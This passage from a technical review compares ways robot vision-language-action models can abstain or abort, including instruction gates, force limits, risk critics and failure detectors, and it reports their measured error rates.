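The simplest rule outside the model blocks all movement when there is no instruction. It doesn't block movement when the instruction is meaningless, and the models responded to "do something" and "xxx" much as they did to an empty instruction. Jang and colleagues therefore tested a gate that compares the model's first planned movements with those it would plan for an empty instruction. If the two are nearly the same, the instruction has had little effect, so the gate holds the arm still. For five of the six models, the gate held the arm still for at least 96% of inputs that specified no task and wrongly blocked at most 5% of real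 instructions. For the sixth model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the gate blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of nonsense ones.

The gate decides only once, before the robot moves. Checking again later would probably work less well, because the planned movements for different instructions differ most at the start.

A robot could stop mid-movement when contact force exceeds a limit, but the right limit depends on the task. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, replayed expert demonstrations in simulation and found that a single limit of 50 newtons would have flagged 92% of the demonstrations of moving butter. Across all tasks, 45% of proposed actions counted as unsafe under that limit, compared with 8.6% under limits based on the forces experts normally use for each object. The choice of limit therefore affects both how often the robot stops and how many of its stops a tester counts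 as correct.

The closest experiment in these studies used the robot's existing motor outputs rather than adding the abort action ⊥ as an extra one. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a model called GR00T N1.7, replacing 15% of the instructions with empty, vague or random text and training the model to hold still in response. Given such instructions, the three resulting models never completed a task and almost never touched anything. But small movements added up over the 300 steps of an episode, and in two of the models the arm often drifted by 5 centimetres or more. A separate stop output that locked the arm would prevent this drift.

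When an instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, all three models started moving every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes. They had learned to recognize empty or meaningless instructions, but not to judge whether the robot could carry out a task. To learn when to abort during movement, a model would also need what successful demonstrations don't provide: examples of attempts going wrong, with some measure of whether stopping at that point was better than continuing.

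A separate critic can add abstention without changing the VLA model. In *BOKBO*, the model proposes several candidate movements, and a small network uses the camera images, the arm's position and the task to predict whether the selected one will exceed the force limit. The robot abstains if the predicted risk is too high. In simulation, this reduced violations from 8.6% to 3.1% of executed decisions at 80% coverage. Reported task success rose from 68% to 71%, but this figure presumably excludes abstentions, because abstaining can't make a failing attempt succeed.

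The amount of disagreement between the candidates, a signal that takes less computation, had almost no correlation with violations. It mainly tracked the random noise that Singh and colleagues added to generate the candidates, with a correlation of 0.98.

*BOKBO* presents its 5% limit as a guarantee about executed decisions, but its formula divides violations by all decisions, including abstentions. At 80% coverage, that allows violations in up to 6.25% of executed decisions. The stricter limit of 5% of executed decisions held in 86% of random splits of the data. Wu and Rus avoid this problem by dividing errors by the number of accepted diagnoses. *BOKBO* also measures coverage per decision, so a robot that makes several decisions per episode would complete fewer than 80% of its episodes without abstaining.

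*Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to predict, while the robot is working, whether it could still complete the task after each part of a planned sequence of movements. This prediction determines how much of the sequence the robot executes. A designer could build an abort rule on the same prediction by stopping the robot when no part of the plan looks acceptable.

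Izzo and colleagues' detector, like the gate, decides before the robot moves. On a real robot arm, 34 of its 40 abstentions prevented a failure. Aborting this early loses little, but the detector can't react if a person later moves the object.

They also scored two detectors for monitoring a robot during an attempt. The better one, SAFE, caught 70% of failures on a standard set of simulated tasks and wrongly flagged 18% of successes. At those rates, the robot in the opening example would abort about 33 of 100 episodes and have a selective failure rate of about 13%, close to its original rate but at lower coverage. The comparison didn't include how early SAFE raised the alarm. Before the robot grasped the object, an abort might carry a penalty of 1, but if the object was already slipping, an abort might not prevent anything.
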